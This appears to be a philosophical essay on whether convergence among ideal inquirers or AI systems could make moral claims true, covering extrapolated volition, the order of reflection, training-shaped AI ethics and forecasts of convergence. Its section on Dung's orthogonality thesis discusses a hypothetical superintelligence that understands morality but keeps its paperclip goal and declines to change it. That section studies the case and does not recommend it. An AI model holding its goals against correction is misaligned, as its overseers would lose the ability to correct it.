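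A group limited to human beings would converge more easily but is harder to justify. Yudkowsky starts with everyone alive and lets their extrapolated wishes decide whether to include chimpanzees. He argues for including everyone by imagining terrorists who are building a superintelligence and sincerely want to avoid a terrible mistake. We would advise them not to consult only people who share their religion, and they would give us similar advice.

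This is an argument about how to build an AI fairly, and it doesn't show that the group's agreement would make anything right. Yudkowsky admits that if 80 per cent of people turned out to be selfish on reflection, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He refuses to rule this out with a list of guaranteed rights because he expects he would get at least three out of ten wrong. That is a reasonable policy for a designer worried about their own mistakes. But if moral truth were whatever the majority converged on, excluding the minority would then be right. Arbital's version avoids this result because what "right" means when one person says it doesn't depend on anyone else's vote, but on that version there is no single moral truth for everyone.

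### Stating the ideal conditions without moral terms

Defining wrong acts as those that fair and wise inquirers would condemn is circular, because deciding who is fair is already a moral question. Firth avoids the most obvious circle by giving his observer knowledge of non-moral facts only. Yudkowsky defines wisdom in steps. People can ask how they would define wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, though not how they would define it if they were wiser. The wiser self that results can then choose the next definition.

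Two learners that knew every fact and thought very fast could still disagree about whether a simple theory should override a strong intuition. Firth's observer has no personal stake in anything, but someone who thinks parents ought to favour their own children may object that defining the observer this way already assumes a disputed moral view. Arbital's account has to distinguish valid arguments from stimuli that merely change people's minds, such as a pattern of pixels that hacks the brain, and it does so by appealing to standards that people would endorse.

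Appealing to the standards someone endorses avoids the circularity, because which standards they endorse is a psychological fact. But learners with different standards will then have different ideal conditions, so we have less reason to expect them to converge. Convergence is more likely if an account builds more moral content into those conditions.

### Results that depend on the order of reflection

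A learner that applies Bayes' rule to a fixed list of theories, with fixed likelihoods, ends with the same credences whatever order the evidence comes in. But reflection also includes inventing theories, choosing new experiences and revising one's own standards, and the order of these steps can matter.

A LessWrong post co-written by the user crazy88 describes the philosopher David Sobel's version of this problem. Some lives can be judged only by living them, and living one may make a person unable to judge another fairly. Someone who spent 20 years as a hermit and then 20 as a parent might rank those lives differently from someone who lived them in the opposite order. Each person therefore has many idealised selves, which may give conflicting advice. Erasing the memory of each life before the next would keep the judgements separate, but Sobel objects that recovering all the memories at once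 could distort the person's judgement or drive them mad.

The post's answer, inspired by Nick Bostrom, is a parliament in which a computer would simulate versions of a person that had developed along different paths, and some of them would vote and trade with one another. According to the post, this may not work as a definition of value, which has to give a clear answer in every case. It is more plausible as a way for an AI to find out roughly what someone values. Even then, the answer could depend on the voting rule, just as Borda counts and Nash learning led to different advice about the shoplifting friend.

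Another option is to count as true only the conclusions that every acceptable order would lead to. If all of them lead inquirers to condemn torturing a child for fun but only 60 per cent lead them to condemn white lies, the torture is wrong and there is no fact about whether white lies are wrong. This fits superassertibility well and would keep the least disputed part of morality, but it would give no answer in many of the cases where utilitarianism and the duty-based theory conflict.

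### Agreement that builders manufacture

Training changed which ethical views Del Pinal and colleagues' models endorsed, so a company could presumably train all its future systems to favour utilitarianism. If agreement among AI systems constituted moral truth, the company would have made utilitarianism true, and different training would have made it false.

Arbital's pill case suggests that retraining a system changes which question it answers but not what people mean by "right". If so, the company can't change human morality by retraining the system. But this reply takes people's present standards as given, and parents and teachers shaped those too.

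A second reply would exclude any agreement reached by a process that could just as easily have produced agreement on the opposite view. The company's training fails this test, but ordinary upbringing may also fail it, since a child who learns loyalty to one village could have learned loyalty to its rival. An argument that works for only one conclusion could pass the test even if it persuades people only by exploiting a blind spot.

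Requiring learners to reach the same view after opposed training seems more promising. Builders could defeat this requirement by making a system that never changes its mind, but Peirce could answer that such a system isn't investigating. Openness to evidence is a standard for all inquiry, so excluding the system on this ground doesn't assume any moral theory. But the standard doesn't define what counts as moral evidence, and the truster and the sceptic could both meet it.

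Yudkowsky tries to limit the builders' influence directly. He would allow them about three attempts at defining what people want, and choosing among three options gives them log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of influence over the future. A "Last Judge" might then approve or reject the outcome, but could not edit it. He accepts that different starting definitions might still lead to different stable results. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* records a dispute on this point. The AI researcher Nate Soares had said that it shouldn't matter who does the job, because there should be an endpoint that doesn't depend on the path taken, and his critic called this "literally false".

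### Forecasts of convergence

The convergent morality thesis predicts that a sizeable share of all possible minds would want roughly the same things after extrapolation, and that we would also come to think these things good. It doesn't require moral realism, because it is a claim about where minds would end up, whether or not moral facts cause them to converge.

The main argument for convergence starts from the observation that people often change their moral views for reasons their earlier selves would have found persuasive, and that many would trust a thoughtful person who had reflected for longer than they had. Vertebrates and octopuses evolved similar eyes separately. Similarly, social animals on other planets might face similar problems of cooperation and arrive at similar moral ideas.

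Societies that face the same problems can adopt the same rules without having the same goals. One that ultimately valued paperclips and another that valued staples would probably both forbid theft, but they would still disagree about what to make. One proponent of the thesis puts its probability at about 75 per cent, but gives only 45 per cent to human morality converging through reflection on something that some alien minds would share. Much of the difference presumably comes from another route to convergence, in which minds that cannot communicate predict one another's choices and settle on a common aim as a kind of bargain. The proponent calls the estimate "non-robust". Convergence by bargaining also would not show that anyone had changed their mind about morality.

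The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are much more doubtful. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they ask whether most people with power would come to hold an accurate view of what is good and be motivated to act on it, which they call widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. They argue that present agreement is weak evidence for it because health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any goal. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only satisfied preferences can both support curing disease. But with advanced technology, the first might want to create beings in undifferentiated bliss, with few preferences left to satisfy.

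They also argue that small differences will grow, because people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who set out from the same spot are still close together after 10 metres, whichever way they walk. But if their directions differ by 5 degrees, they will be about 14 kilometres apart after 100 miles. People who can redesign their own minds, or consult AI advisers with different training, could diverge much further.

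The analogy assumes that nothing pulls the walkers together. Suppose two walkers start at the same point on a line and take random steps of equal size. After 10,000 steps they will typically be about 140 steps apart. If each step also takes them 1 per cent of the way towards a common point, the typical gap levels off at about 10 steps. The two forecasts therefore differ mainly on whether reflection draws learners towards a common point. Neither human history nor current AI systems provide much evidence about reflection on that scale.

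MacAskill and Moorhouse's more general argument is a dilemma. If there are objective moral facts, the truth may strike most people as strange, and they may avoid learning it or learn it without caring. If there are none, MacAskill and Moorhouse see little reason to expect different ways of reflecting to reach the same conclusions, because ethics has many "free parameters". Even two committed utilitarians would need to agree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. If there were 20 such questions and the two had an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each, they would have a 12 per cent chance of agreeing on all 20.

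Free parameters threaten Peirce's and Firth's accounts of moral truth because they could keep even ideal inquirers from agreeing. Powerful people who refuse to reflect do not threaten these accounts, which concern what inquirers would conclude if they did reflect. How much such disagreement matters also depends on how exact the agreement has to be. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that only a narrow range of futures would be close to the best possible, so on their view even a small disagreement could leave the future far short of it. They put more hope in partial convergence combined with trade. For example, people who want to preserve nature could keep the Earth while utilitarians settle distant galaxies.

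### Agreeing about morality without being moved by it

Two systems could have the same credences in every moral theory and still act in opposite ways. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung (2024) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals (the things an agent wants for their own sake) are independent. He considers the objection that a superintelligent system would understand morality better than we do and therefore become moral. He mentions the observation that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported the Nazis as apparent support for a link between intellect and moral insight.

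Dung replies that the thesis allows a system to know what is moral and to be able to reconsider its goals, but that the system usually has no reason to change them. If its only final goal is to make paperclips, adopting a moral goal would probably lead to fewer paperclips, so the change would be a mistake by its present standards. He also rejects an objection that combines moral realism with internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate the people who make them.

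If Dung is right, agreement in credences doesn't guarantee anything about conduct. His thesis is also a problem for Smith's account, which requires fully rational agents to converge in their desires. If a fully rational agent could want only paperclips, such agents would not all converge, and by Smith's standard there would be no moral facts. Smith could answer that full rationality involves more than choosing good means to one's goals, and Dung's argument about instrumental reasons does not by itself refute this. The accounts of Peirce, Wright and Firth avoid the problem because they don't require every intelligent agent to care about the truth.

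### Two systems whose credences never meet

Suppose two advanced systems have considered all the evidence, and neither can find an error in the other's reasoning. One settles on a credence of 0.9 in utilitarianism and the other on 0.1, and each gives the rest to the duty-based theory.

Robust realists think that moral facts don't depend on what anyone would believe, so on their view the stalemate doesn't affect what is right. If utilitarianism is true, the first system's error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 and the second's is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. If the duty-based theory is true, these figures are reversed. Realists can say that at least one system is badly wrong, perhaps because of its prior or its likelihoods, but they may have no way to tell which.

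Constructivists think that a correct procedure of reasoning makes moral claims true, so they would first ask whether both systems had followed it. If both had but still favored different theories, and the procedure is the same for everyone, there is no truth about which theory is correct. The systems might still agree on most verdicts, and those could be true. Other constructivists start the procedure from each agent's own values and would allow each system its own moral truth.

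To a relativist, "right" means right by some set of standards, so both systems may be correct by their own standards. On this view, their credences did not converge because they were about different questions. The systems could still conflict over what to do, but more evidence about morality would not resolve that conflict.

Error theorists hold that moral claims are meant to describe facts that don't exist, and are therefore all false. On this view, both systems divided all their credence between two false theories, so each has an error of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which would be the same if both had settled on 0.9. *Ethics Without Errors* discusses the "Now What?" problem of what to do with moral language if error theory is true, and argues that some proposed answers may be inconsistent with the reasons for accepting error theory.
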